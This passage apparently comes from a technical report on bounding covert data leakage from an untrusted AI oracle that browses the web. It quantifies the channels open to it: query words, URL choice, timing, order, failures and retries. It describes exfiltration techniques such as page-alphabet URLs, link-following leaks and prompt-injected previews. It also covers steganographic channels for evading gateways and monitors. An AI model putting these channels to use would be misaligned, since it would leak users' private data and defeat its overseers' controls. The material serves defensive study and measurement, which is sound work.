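Yuan and colleagues prove two results. The first is that every message to the cloud depends only on the public view, the cloud's own replies and the answer the user sees. The cloud never receives a draft, a rejected token or the local model's probabilities, so the content of the messages reveals nothing beyond the answer. This is true even if the cloud is malicious.

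The second result limits how much the answer itself reveals. With a budget of β, the cloud's record of the session departs from the reference process by at most β, so the mutual information between the private document and that record, given the public view, is also at most β. Budgets add up across answers, so ten answers about one document at 4 nats each can reveal at most 40 nats, or about 58 bits.

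Strong protection requires very small budgets. With a budget of 4 nats, the chance of guessing a random six-digit code can be as high as 34%. Holding that chance to 1 in 1,000 would require a budget of 0.006 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit, which leaves the private document almost no influence on the answer.

Neither theorem covers timing, although the device's pauses can depend on how long it takes to process the private document. ADLER limits what the cloud can learn from the user, but the cloud can still influence the user because its model supplies the reference.

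The proof doesn't require the local model to be honest, because the ledger counts any shift, whatever its cause. But trusted code has to calculate the count and draw each token. If the local model could pick the tokens itself, it could choose words that spelled out a secret while the ledger recorded too small a shift.

### The audit and the cost

Yuan and colleagues checked the first theorem against working software. They ran ADLER through the same hidden-code test in which a rival protocol's rejected drafts exposed the code in 5 of 48 sessions, and ADLER never sent the code outside the answer. Using only the public view, the answers and the cloud's replies, they also reconstructed all 57,372 message records of the answer-only methods they tested. This is strong evidence that the software does what the theorem describes.

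With no cap, ADLER gave the code in 46 of the 48 answers to questions that asked for it, and the cloud received those answers. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, ADLER never gave the code. The theorem did not guarantee this result at 16 nats, because a six-digit code contains only 13.8 nats and could have leaked in full.

The main test of usefulness was GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The researchers replaced every number in the cloud's copy with a placeholder, so the cloud could work out the method but not the result. Working alone, a local model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 41% of 300 problems. With uncapped ADLER it solved 83%, and ADLER counted an average of 72 nats (104 bits) per answer. A local model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 67% to 85%, with an average of 52 nats (75 bits) per answer. Sending the cloud the full problem gave 92%.

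Capping the charge removed most of this gain. The figures below come from a single run of the smaller local model, with stricter marking that required the answer in a set format.

| Budget per answer | In bits | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cloud model only) | 0 | 1% |
| 16 nats | 23 | 1% |
| 32 nats | 46 | 6% |
| 64 nats | 92 | 49% |
| No cap (71 nats spent on average) | 102 | 75% |

The final result of such a problem is usually a short number, but these answers also include every step. Numerals accounted for 30% of the bits counted with the smaller model and 43% with the larger one, so more than half came from other tokens.

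ADLER also spends time communicating with the cloud. An answer needed 52 requests on average, which the researchers estimate would take 5.4 seconds on a typical connection, compared with 29.6 seconds if the device sent a request for every token.

For arithmetic, the cloud can instead write a short program using the placeholders, which the device runs offline on the real numbers. This solved 69% of the problems and sent nothing derived from the private numbers, so it is the better choice for anyone who can't accept a count of 75 to 104 bits.

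The program method doesn't suit questions about documents, which may not require any calculation. The answers to these questions were short, and half of them came to no more than 10 nats (14 bits) with the smaller local model and no cap. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, allowing 16 nats raised the score from 0.10 for the cloud alone to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the small model scored 0.15 without sending the cloud anything.

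## Counting the bits in search queries and web addresses

The oracle's answer in the worked session carries 5 bits. Each search query can carry 25 times as much, and if the oracle could make up its own web addresses, a single page request could carry over 100 times as much.

### One query and one address

A query of exactly eight words from a 50,000-word vocabulary is one of 50,000⁸ possible queries, so its capacity is

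8 × log₂ 50,000 = 124.9 bits.

The ten queries together can carry 1,249 bits, which is more than a 160-character text message at seven bits per character.

Some of this capacity does little for the search. Eight different words can go in 8! = 40,320 orders, so the gateway could remove up to 15.3 bits per query by sorting the words alphabetically, though this would spoil searches for an exact phrase. The gateway should also put every query in lower case, because an oracle that could choose whether to capitalize each word's first letter could send 8 more bits per query.

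A web address can hold more information than a search query. Suppose the oracle can write any 100 characters, using upper- and lower-case letters, digits and four punctuation marks. That gives 66 options for each character and 100 × log₂ 66 ≈ 604 bits for the address, enough for 30 random six-digit codes.

The count is much lower if the oracle has to pick an existing address. A choice among *k* addresses carries at most log₂ *k* bits. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound for AI agents.

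| What the oracle can choose | Capacity per request |
|---|---|
| Any 100 characters from a set of 66 | 604.4 bits |
| Any eight words from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 124.9 bits |
| One of ten billion known addresses | 33.2 bits |
| One of 36 pages on a website | 5.2 bits |
| One of ten search results | 3.3 bits |

In the worked session, the ten page fetches carry 33 bits in all, so the queries can carry almost 40 times as much as the choice of pages.

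### Subtracting what outsiders already know

A pick from a list of *k* addresses counts as log₂ *k* bits, however long the address is, if the list is treated as public knowledge. In 2008, Borders and Prakash applied this idea to ordinary web traffic in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*. They wanted to catch hackers or dishonest employees who hide stolen data in normal browsing. Software that searches traffic for known card numbers misses encrypted data, so Borders and Prakash set out to measure the most information the traffic could contain, whatever its form.

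Most of a web request is predictable. The browser repeats its version and preferred language each time, returns cookies that the server sent earlier, and usually asks for an address that appeared as a link on a previous page. Borders and Prakash (2009), in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, developed the method further. A patent application by Borders (2009), *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, sets out the steps:

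1. The program lists the links on every page that the server has sent. It runs the page's scripts in a simulated browser to find links that they create.
2. It looks for the new address in four groups: links on the referring page that a browser loads automatically, such as images; links on that page that a user chooses to follow; all links seen so far; and past requests. Recording the group takes 2 bits.
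3. It adds log₂ *n* bits to identify the address within a group of *n*.
4. If no address matches exactly, it adds the edit distance, which is the size of the list of changes that would turn the closest known address into the new one.
5. It adds any unexpected content in the rest of the request, and an allowance for timing.

Following one of 64 links on a page takes 2 + 6 = 8 bits, not counting timing. Small edits carry more information than they appear to, because the AI also chooses where to make them. Changing one character in a 100-character address could produce 100 × 65 = 6,500 different addresses, which takes 12.7 bits.

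Borders tested the method on 507,505 requests that ten volunteers made over 30 days. The average request contained 980 bytes, of which the method counted 15.8. Gzip, a general compression program given the same earlier traffic, compressed it to 132 bytes. On average, the method discounted 98.5% of a request's bytes.

In a session of web mail, the 2008 program, which could not run scripts, counted 73.3 bytes per request. The later program, with its simulated browser, counted only 7.8. No program can find every link that a script might create, but missing one makes the count too high, which is safer for a budget than a count that is too low.

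A ledger has to measure each request separately rather than count every one as the average of 15.8 bytes. Requests that matched a known link usually took a few bytes, but many of the others took a few hundred. If the ledger counted them all the same, an oracle could put all its information in the large requests, and the ledger would undercount it.

### Queries written by a language model

The method works well for page fetches. In the worked session, the gateway has each list of ten results, so it can count log₂ 10 bits for each pick and refuse any address that isn't on the list. It doesn't need to add the 2 bits for the group or compute an edit distance.

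Search queries are much harder. Borders' program counts every byte of text that a user types into a form, because nothing in the earlier traffic determines it. A 50-character query would count as 50 bytes, or 400 bits, over three times the 125 bits we get from the vocabulary. The program saves space by recognising repetition, which helps little here because an oracle writes something new for each search.

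Borders suggests leaving typed text out of the count if the company trusts the user and has a secure device to record the keystrokes. That exception cannot apply here, since the oracle writes the queries and the company is counting bits because it doesn't trust the oracle.

The gateway can instead restrict the vocabulary, treating words much as Borders and Prakash treat links. Suppose the oracle may use only words from the question and from pages it has already received, up to 500 different words. An eight-word query then carries 8 × log₂ 500 = 71.7 bits. The limit is necessary because a website could otherwise send a page containing all 50,000 words and restore the full 125 bits. ChatGPT's follow-up query about the drug CHS-114 would still be possible if the drug's name appeared in the first set of results. However, the oracle could not search for a useful technical term that it knew only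 from its training.

A second approach is to count the bits in queries by compressing them, as for a free-text answer, using a fixed model that is given only the question and the public search results. A query to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million would then count as about 20 bits, and ten such queries as about 200 bits instead of 1,249.

Good queries may often contain more bits than that, because a search query has little of the grammar that makes many words in a chatbot conversation predictable. The count would also be highest when the notes lead the oracle to search for an unexpected compound. This is inconvenient for the research but correct, because the search provider can learn something about the notes from such a query.

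### Fetching only addresses that a crawler has seen

OpenAI announced a simpler restriction on addresses on January 28, 2026. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. This program explores public pages and has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT either looks for another site or shows the user a warning and waits for permission.

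OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites but found it was not enough by itself. A trusted site can redirect visitors to another site, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people may learn to click through them.

Under the new rule, an oracle can no longer write addresses freely. It cannot, for example, add a code from the laboratory notes to the end of an address, because the crawler would not have seen the resulting address. If the index contains ten billion addresses, the capacity of a fetch falls from 604 bits to 33. That is still more than the 19.9 bits in a random six-digit code. It also equals the combined capacity of all ten page fetches in the worked session, since choosing from ten results ten times also gives 10¹⁰ possibilities.

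A user who accepts a warning lets the AI fetch an address outside the index, so the ledger has to count that address as free text. The rule must also cover every product that fetches pages. ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier check, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red.

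### Public pages as an alphabet

Rehberger's post also explains how someone could still use the remaining capacity. The owner of a website with 36 pages in the index can assign each page a letter from A to Z or a digit from 0 to 9. Each fetch then gives the owner log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits, although every address is public and contains nothing private. Rehberger first described this channel in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in the technical paper on its new rule. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a researcher used the same channel to get around an earlier rule that let ChatGPT open addresses only exactly as it had received them.

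The owner of the 36 pages receives fewer than the full index's 33 bits per fetch, because the owner cannot see which pages the oracle opens elsewhere. But the set can grow, and with 1,000 indexed pages, two fetches are enough to send a six-digit code. Rehberger mentions vocabularies of thousands of pages.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, including those in search results. This set grows during a session. After ten searches with ten results each, the oracle can choose among up to 100 addresses, or 6.6 bits per fetch. Ten fetches at that point would carry 66 bits, twice the figure in the worked session, where each fetch has its own list of ten. To keep to the lower figure, a gateway has to discard each list when the next one arrives.

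The rule also depends on who supplies the addresses. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these attacks, describes how Ayush Paul found a gap in the Claude chat app, which at the time could also open links on pages it had fetched. A website could offer a link for each letter, each leading to a new page with another set of links. By following such links, Claude revealed a user's name, home city and employer. With 26 links per page, each step carries 4.7 bits. Borders and Prakash's method would have counted the bits in every step, because it counts the links on each page regardless of who wrote them. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting Claude open links from fetched pages.

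### Caching and a ban on repeat visits

Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, proposes that the system either keep a copy of each page for a while and reuse it, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either way, the website receives only the first visit to each address, so a message that repeats a letter becomes harder to send.

The effect on capacity is small. If the oracle makes ten fetches from 36 pages and can repeat them, it has 36¹⁰ options, or 51.7 bits. Without repeats it has 36 choices for the first fetch, 35 for the second and so on down to 27, or

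log₂ (36 × 35 × … × 27) = 49.7 bits.

The remedy saves 2 bits out of almost 52, and it saves even less on a larger website.

| Indexed pages on the site | Ten fetches, repeats allowed | Ten fetches, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 51.7 bits | 49.7 bits |
| 360 | 84.9 bits | 84.7 bits |
| 3,600 | 118.1 bits | 118.1 bits |

A cache that lasts only a few minutes, which Rehberger suggests would probably be enough, is weaker still. In the ten-minute worked session, a five-minute cache would let the oracle send five fetches near the start and choose from all 36 pages again in the second half, which gives 50.9 bits.

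The ban on repeat fetches matters more in long sessions. With repeats, 100 fetches from 36 pages could carry 517 bits, and the total would keep rising with every fetch. Without them, the site's owner can never receive more than about 140 bits from the choice and order of pages. This ceiling applies only to that set of pages, so the company also needs to limit the number of fetches. Anthropic lets developers set such a limit, but the tool has none by default.

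Caching works much better if the cache is filled before the session begins. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits browsing to stored copies, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. If OpenAI chose and stored those copies without using the conversation, websites receive 0 bits from the oracle's choice of page. But OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says search results may be limited, unavailable or out of date. A company that needs live pages could instead fetch every result on each list, which also hides the oracle's choice.

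### Requests that an answer triggers

The user's app can send another page request after the oracle has answered. If the answer includes an image, the app may fetch it without a click. Messaging apps similarly fetch links to show previews. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* warns that these previews can expose data as soon as an AI agent's message arrives, and reports that the agent OpenClaw had this problem by default on Telegram. Willison (2024) explains that an app that posts messages on Slack can turn off previews for its own links.

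Lists of approved websites have also failed to prevent leaks. In two cases that Willison collected, the list included a site that an attacker could use to receive data. Salesforce's AgentForce was allowed to load images from a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data in their server logs. The email assistant Superhuman was allowed to load images from docs.google.com, where a Google Form can store data from an image's address.

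An automatic fetch doesn't necessarily increase the session's total. If the address appears in the answer and the ledger already includes the answer's whole text, the website can't learn more bits from the address than the ledger includes. But the fetch gives those bits to a new observer. The company that reads the answer already knows the codes in the laboratory notes, but if an image address contains one of them, the website's owner learns it too.

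The worked session avoids this problem because the gateway's standard sentences contain no links. For free-text answers, the gateway can remove images and display addresses as plain text. The user can still open an address, so its bits have to stay in the count.

Checking the oracle's final answer won't reveal requests it sent earlier. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed web pages containing hostile instructions. Private data left the system in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the final answer missed 95% of these leaks. The agent used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, and could see the private data directly, so these rates may not apply to stronger systems. Splitting the data across several requests reduced their measure of leakage in a single request by 73% and got past simple filters. It would not affect a ledger that adds up the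 capacity of every request, because a 20-bit code needs at least 20 bits in total even if the oracle sends it in four parts.

### Redirects, headers and domain lookups

Even a page request with an approved address can have other features that the oracle might vary.

A redirect is a server's instruction to request a different address. The server chooses the new address, so following it automatically gives the oracle no extra choice. But another website then sees the visit, and the gateway has to check the new address before sending anything there. If the oracle can decide when to stop following redirects, it can send information through that choice. Lan and colleagues allowed chains of up to three redirects. An oracle that could stop after zero, one, two or three would have four options, or 2 bits per fetch.

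Headers are lines that accompany a request, giving details such as the browser version, the preferred language and the page that contained the link. Borders and Prakash count most headers once, and after that count only the changes. They compare cookies with the values that the server sent, because at least one existing program hides data in altered cookies. If an oracle could choose one of 20 preferred languages for each of its ten page fetches, the headers would carry 43 bits, more than the choice of pages. The gateway can reduce this to zero by writing all the headers itself and using the same values every time.

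An oracle could also send information by choosing which of a page's images and scripts to load. A browser normally loads all of them, so Borders and Prakash count up to 1 bit for each file that the system can load or skip. On a page with 40 such files, an oracle that controlled the loading could send 40 bits, even if the page was one of only ten search results. The gateway should load all of these files or none. Loading none is simpler and keeps the outside servers that host them from seeing the visit.

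Before fetching a page, the system usually has to look up the website's domain name. If the gateway looks up names only for pages it is about to fetch, the lookups add nothing to the count, because the page addresses already determine them. But an oracle that could look up any name would have another free-text channel. A name containing 60 freely chosen letters and digits carries 310 bits, and the lookup can reach the domain owner's name server even if no such website exists. The gateway therefore has to approve the full address before it looks up the name.

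## Counting the bits in the number, order, timing and failure of requests

The oracle could send a message through the timing and order of its requests, and by choosing which ones fail, even if a gateway checked every word and address in the worked session. The timing of the 20 requests can carry 123 bits, almost as many as an extra search query.

### Timing

The oracle sends its 20 requests in 20 of the 600 one-second slots. The number of ways to choose those slots is 600! / (20! × 580!), written C(600,20), which is about 10³⁷. The capacity is therefore

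log₂ C(600,20) = 123.0 bits,

enough for six random six-digit codes. In general, *k* requests in *n* slots, with at most one per slot, can carry log₂ C(n,k) bits.

The figure of 123 bits assumes that no observer can time a request more precisely than to the second. The gateway can ensure this by holding each request until the next whole second. Otherwise the count depends on the precision of the observer's clock, and Jeong and colleagues, for example, logged their agents' visits to the millisecond.

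| Precision of the timing | Slots in ten minutes | Capacity of 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 | 0 bits |
| 10 seconds | 60 | 51.9 bits |
| 1 second | 600 | 123.0 bits |
| 10 milliseconds | 60,000 | 256.4 bits |
| 1 millisecond | 600,000 | 322.8 bits |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds about 66 bits (20 × log₂ 10), and the total has no upper limit unless something blurs the times. With 30-second slots, the 20 requests fill all 20 slots, so the schedule is fixed and the capacity is zero.

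### How far noise lowers the timing capacity

Busy servers and networks delay requests unpredictably, so an observer may not know exactly when the oracle sent them. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) calculates how much information gets through a queue with random delays. A sender chooses when to hand packets to a server, which processes them one at a time and takes a random time over each. The observer sees only when the packets leave.

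For a given average processing time, the capacity is lowest when processing times follow an exponential distribution. In that case, knowing how long the server has already spent on a packet doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The capacity is then 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, per average processing time. With an average of one second, the sender could send 318 bits in ten minutes, but would need about 220 requests.

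Fewer requests carry less. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* gives the capacity of the exponential queue as

C(λ) = λ log(μ/λ),

where λ is the number of requests per second and μ is the number that the server can process per second. The worked session has λ = 1/30. With μ = 1, the capacity is (1/30) × log₂ 30 = 0.16 bits per second, or 98 bits in ten minutes. A better clock does not raise this figure, because the uncertainty comes from the server.

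The company would still be wrong to count 98 bits instead of 123. The exponential queue is the best case for the company, and other delays with the same average can hide much less. A server that always took one second would hide nothing, because the observer could subtract the second. The 98 bits are also an average, so an observer could learn more in a session where the delays happened to be short.

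A browsing oracle can also see when its pages arrive and adjust its later requests. Anantharam and Verdú showed that such feedback doesn't raise the capacity of the exponential queue. But *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times* (2023) proves that full feedback does raise capacity whenever the processing time has a maximum, as it would in a gateway that times out slow requests.

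Processing requests in parallel also weakens the protection. Sundaresan and Verdú (2006) found in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels* that a second or third server lets significantly more information through. With unlimited servers the capacity is infinite, because a sender can release requests in large batches whose random delays average out.

The gateway could add delays, but these slow a leak without stopping it. In *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* (2000), Sundaresan and Verdú considered a server that tries to jam the message by holding packets. However the server arranges the delays, the sender can still send 1/e nats in the time of one average total delay. Raising that average from one second to two cuts the guaranteed rate from 0.53 to 0.27 bits per second. Limiting the slots is safer because it caps the number of patterns an observer can see, and that cap doesn't depend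 on chance.

### Number

If the oracle could send anywhere from 0 to 20 requests, the number alone would carry log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits. But anyone who can see which slots contain requests can already count them, so adding these 4.4 bits to the 123 would count the same information twice. Allowing fewer than 20 requests adds only 0.05 bits. It increases the number of timing patterns by 3.6%, because there are far fewer ways to place 19 requests than 20.

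The separate figure of 4.4 bits is useful when an observer sees only the total number of requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a program that fetches the same harmless page n times, where n is a secret number. Every request is identical, so a filter that looks for private data finds nothing, but the website can learn the number by counting the requests in its access log.

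Sending information through the number of requests is inefficient. A six-digit code could take 999,999 requests, whereas timing can convey it with a handful. Tallam and Miller suggest capping repeated requests or combining them into one. A cap of *n* requests limits the count to log₂(n + 1) bits.

### Order

The 20 requests consist of 10 searches and 10 fetches, which can alternate or come in any other order. There are C(20,10) = 184,756 ways to arrange the two types, so their order adds

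log₂ C(20,10) = 17.5 bits.

This figure is slightly too high, because the first request must be a search. The oracle has nothing to fetch until it has a list of results. Excluding the impossible arrangements leaves 16.5 bits, but the higher figure is simpler and safe to use.

We can check the total by dividing the slots between observers. The search provider sees 10 queries in 600 slots, and the choice of slots can carry 70.4 bits. The websites together see 10 fetches in the remaining 590 slots, which can carry 70.1 bits. The sum is 140.5 bits, the same as 123.0 for timing plus 17.5 for order.

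Liang and colleagues give a different formula, log₂ m!, for the order of *m* pages, which applies when the set of pages is fixed and only their order can vary. In the worked session, adding log₂ 20! = 61 bits would count the order twice, because the company already counts the content of the first query, the second query and so on separately.

If the gateway hides the oracle's choice by fetching all ten results on each list, it must also choose the order of the fetches. If the oracle sets the order, the factorial formula shows that each list can carry log₂ 10! = 21.8 bits, and ten lists can carry 218. Choosing one page from each of the ten lists carries only 33 bits in total, so fetching every result would make the leak more than six times larger.

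### Size

If an observer can distinguish *b* sizes of request, the size of each request can carry up to log₂ *b* bits. An oracle that could pad each request with 0 to 1,000 extra bytes could send almost 10 bits per request, or 199 bits over the session. It could also send information by choosing how much of a file to request.

The worked session allows neither, but its queries still differ in length because some words are longer than others. These differences add nothing to the total, because the words determine the length and are already counted. But a network operator who can't read an encrypted query may still see its length, and so learn some of the bits already counted. If eight-word queries could be anywhere from 16 to 120 letters long, the operator could learn up to 6.7 bits from each.

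### Failure

The oracle can make each of its 20 requests well formed or deliberately malformed, which gives 2²⁰ patterns, or 20 bits. With one correct form and four recognisably different errors, the capacity would rise to 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. A malformed request must also have no room for free text, or the oracle could write a message in it.

Most of this channel disappears if the gateway discards malformed requests without sending any notice outside. An observer then sees only a session with fewer requests, which adds about 0.05 bits to the timing count instead of 20. Errors that come from the website, such as a missing page, need no separate count if they follow from the oracle's choice of address.

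### Blocked runs and automatic retries

A blocked program, like a refused answer, can reveal private information. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found this problem in CaMeL, a system designed to protect AI agents from hostile instructions in the material they read. One language model writes a program to carry out the user's request. Another reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. CaMeL runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that would send private data to the wrong place.

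CaMeL's tracking can miss information that a program reveals by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose a program starts with a public variable set to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's bank balance is low. If the program makes the change, CaMeL marks the variable as private. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable stays public, so CaMeL lets the program send an email that reveals the high balance.

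Even if the tracking were perfect, whether CaMeL blocks a program could still depend on private data, so an observer who can tell that a run stopped may learn one bit. Tallam and Miller describe the same leak for a program that crashes only when a secret meets some condition. One bit may be acceptable, but CaMeL automatically retries after a failure, and each retry can test a different fact about the secret. The retry code lies outside the part of CaMeL that tracks data.

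The number of bits that retries carry depends on when the system stops and what the observer sees. If the system makes up to 20 attempts, stops at its first success and lets the observer see only how many failed, there are 21 possible outcomes, from 0 to 20 failures, which carry 4.4 bits. If it makes all 20 attempts regardless and the observer sees each result, there are 2²⁰ possible outcomes, which carry 20 bits, enough to identify a six-digit code. Retries must draw on the same budget as the original attempt, because if the ledger reset after each failure, every attempt could use the whole budget again.

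Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a programming language for agents with computer-checked security proofs. Its main guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning that private data may affect whether a program finishes but not otherwise affect its public results. They also prove a limit on the remaining leak. If a program fails to finish with probability *d*₁ given one secret and *d*₂ given another, the two distributions of its public results differ by at most (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2.

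For example, if 10% of runs fail with one secret and 2% with the other, the difference is at most 6 percentage points, counting only results from runs that finish. If the observer also notices failures, the same argument gives a limit of 10 points, the larger of the two failure rates. These limits are for one run, so repeated runs can reveal more.

Their agent, Randori, avoids this by writing a program, testing it with simulated tools, and correcting it until it works, all before it sees any real private data. The errors therefore cannot depend on that data. Randori then runs the finished program on the real data without further corrections. On 48 runs of banking tasks, Randori completed 36 with the model GPT-5.2, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its security checks on. Randori can also mark some untrusted data as trusted, which helps explain the difference.

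Tallam and Miller propose a simpler change for crashes, which is to return errors as ordinary results and make the success and failure paths take the same time. They don't measure how well this works. The change would help only if the program's later requests were also the same after a failure as after a success.

### How reliably observers can read these channels

In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published tests of how much a website could learn from agents that were not trying to send a message. The observer in these tests controlled one website and could place a link to it on a page that the agent visited, but could not see traffic to other sites.

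In each trial, the website offered four references, one of which matched what the agent was looking for. The researchers assigned each reference a different signal, such as a link, a number of requests or a delay, and tried to work out the agent's choice from the requests that arrived. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Channel | Most bits per use | Trials that produced a signal | Signals read correctly |
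|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Choice among *k* links | log₂ k | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Number of requests, with *k* possible values | log₂ k | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| Order of *m* pages | log₂ m! | 94.1% | 67.9% |
| Timing, with *b* distinguishable delays | log₂ b | 87.3% | 58.6% |
| Size, with *b* distinguishable sizes | log₂ b | 41.5% | 62.4% |

The choice of link was the most reliable signal and needed only one request. Size often produced no signal because many agents fetched whole files. Variable network delays made timing hard to read, but the website still decoded it correctly more than twice as often as expected by chance.

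Without noise, a choice among four options can carry up to 2 bits. If the website's mistakes fell evenly on the three wrong options, each readable signal would carry about 1.6 bits for links, 0.7 for the number of requests and 0.4 for timing. With 16 links, the website identified the right one only 50% of the time, which under the same assumption is about 1.0 bit, less than with four links.

A ledger shouldn't use these lower figures. The errors came partly from agents that misunderstood the page or planned their requests in unexpected ways. An oracle trying to send a message could choose its signals carefully and repeat them when necessary, so the company has to count the full capacity of each channel.

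### From a few choices to a whole question

Liang and colleagues then built SNOOP, a system that works out what an agent's user asked from the links the agent chooses. It starts with broad subjects and offers more specific links after each choice. If the agent stops responding, SNOOP can repeat a step, go back to a broader subject or resume another line of questioning later. A language model then reconstructs the user's question from the choices.

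The researchers tested SNOOP on four agents, each with three language models. SNOOP recovered the main concepts in 500 questions from the website StackExchange with an average F1 of 0.89. F1 combines the share of SNOOP's guesses that were right with the share of the true concepts it found, and a perfect score is 1. SNOOP also inferred facts about simulated users from longer conversations, with an F1 of 0.80.

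Most of this success came from the agents' choices. When the researchers replaced them with random choices for one agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, the F1 for StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10. These two figures count sessions with no readable choices as zero, while the average of 0.89 leaves them out, though they made up only 6% of the StackExchange tests. The tests also favoured SNOOP by placing its links on pages that agents had visited early in trial runs. A real website owner might reach far fewer agents.

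SNOOP needed an average of 6.5 rounds per StackExchange question. If each round offered four links, the choices would carry at most 13 bits. That is too few to identify a random six-digit code, but people's questions are much more predictable, and a language model can fill in many details once it knows the subject. A small bit budget may therefore protect a password but still reveal a user's interests.

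Existing defences barely affected the results. Liang and colleagues tried four:

- Spotlighting marks web content as untrusted before the model reads it.
- Firewalls removes suspicious instructions from incoming text and unnecessary private details from outgoing requests.
- Task Shield checks that each action serves the user's task.
- Fides labels private and untrusted data and restricts where it can go.

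None of them lowered SNOOP's F1 by more than 0.03. They also did little to stop agents from producing readable choices, and the largest drop was from 94% to 87% of sessions. An agent that picks a relevant link is doing its job, and the address it requests contains no private text. Garby and colleagues note that Fides deliberately doesn't track information that private data reveals by affecting a program's decisions, which is the kind of leak SNOOP uses.

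By contrast, attempts to make the agents send private data directly succeeded in only 0.38% of trials. An agent that is good at refusing to disclose secrets can still reveal a lot through its choices. Liang and colleagues' defence, which fetches linked pages regardless of what the user asked, reduced SNOOP's F1 on StackExchange questions to 0.39.

### What an observer can infer by watching

Jeong and colleagues' eavesdropper only watches which domains the agent visits and offers it no choices. Liang and colleagues adapted this method to their own tests and used it to identify broad subjects or groups of personal traits. It scored an F1 of 0.73 on StackExchange questions but only 0.08 on the longer conversations. These scores don't show exactly how much better SNOOP is, because SNOOP targeted specific concepts and facts and saw only visits to its own website, while the eavesdropper saw every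 domain.

How much an eavesdropper learns depends on how the agent browses. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, the reconstructed questions scored 0.77 out of 1 for matching the purpose of the original when the agent was GPT-Researcher, which visits many sites, and 0.54 when it was Browser-Use. Cutting the number of domains GPT-Researcher visited to a tenth lowered its score to 0.61 and hardly changed the quality of its reports, as rated by an AI model. A tenth of the original 70 or so domains per question is about seven, so the ten fetches in the worked session may be enough for some research tasks.

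Jeong and colleagues also tried hiding the real question among decoys on the same broad subject but with a different aim or focus. Researching one decoy at the same time lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.57. This may protect an honest agent's user, but it could make an information budget worse, because each decoy search gives the oracle another 125 bits of capacity if the oracle writes it. To avoid this, a trusted component would have to write the decoy searches without seeing the private data.

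The eavesdropper did not do consistently better when given the times of the visits as well as the domains. Jeong and colleagues' agents were simply doing research, and their timing revealed little about the question beyond what the domains already had. An oracle could still send up to 123 bits by deliberately choosing the one-second slots in which it makes its requests.

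## Adding the channels up over a session and across sessions

In the worked session, the oracle can send up to 1,448 bits in ten minutes, and only 5 of them are in its answer. This total adds the counts for the answer, the queries, the page choices, and the timing, order and failure of requests. The total is a valid upper limit however the oracle combines these channels, as long as the list of channels is complete.

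### The ledger for one session

A trace combines one value from each channel. If one channel has at most *A* options and another has at most *B*, whatever happens in the first, there are at most *A* × *B* combinations. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

log₂ (A × B) = log₂ A + log₂ B.

For example, 32 answers and 2²⁰ failure patterns make 2²⁵ combinations, or 5 + 20 = 25 bits. The same argument applies to choices the oracle makes one after another. If it never has more than *Nᵢ* options at step *i*, its capacity is at most the sum of log₂ *Nᵢ* over all steps, in bits.

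The channels don't have to be independent. An oracle might let its timing depend on the words of its queries, but this can only rule out some combinations of timing and words.

| Channel | Number of options | Bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 32 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Words of the 10 queries | 50,000⁸⁰ | 1,249 | 86.3% |
| Page choices | 10¹⁰ | 33 | 2.3% |
| Timing | C(600,20) | 123 | 8.5% |
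| Order of searches and fetches | C(20,10) | 18 | 1.2% |
| Failures | 2²⁰ | 20 | 1.4% |
| **Total** | | **1,448** | **100%** |

The total is 181 bytes, enough to send 72 random six-digit codes. The answer makes up about a third of one percent of that. Restricting it to "yes" or "no" would cut the total by 4 bits, while halving the query vocabulary would cut it by 80.

### Overlapping channels

The sum is too high when one channel partly determines another. The 18 bits for order, for example, include 1 bit for impossible arrangements that begin with a fetch.

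The counts for failures and content may overlap. If a malformed request is blank, it can't also carry a query or a page choice. Each fetch then has 11 options (ten pages or a blank request) instead of 20, and failures add 1.4 bits to the session instead of 20. Correcting both overlaps would lower the total by about 20 bits, or 1.4%, so the company can keep the simpler figure with little loss of accuracy.

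Adding up what each observer can receive, instead of what each channel can carry, counts more information twice. The search provider can receive 1,329 bits: 1,249 from the words, 70 from the timing of the queries and 10 from failures. The websites together can receive 114 bits. The network operator can receive up to 174 if the domains reveal which page the oracle picked each time, and the company receives 5. These figures add up to 1,622 bits, but all the observers together can receive at most 1,448, because the operator's view of the timing mostly duplicates what the search provider and the websites see.

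### A missing channel

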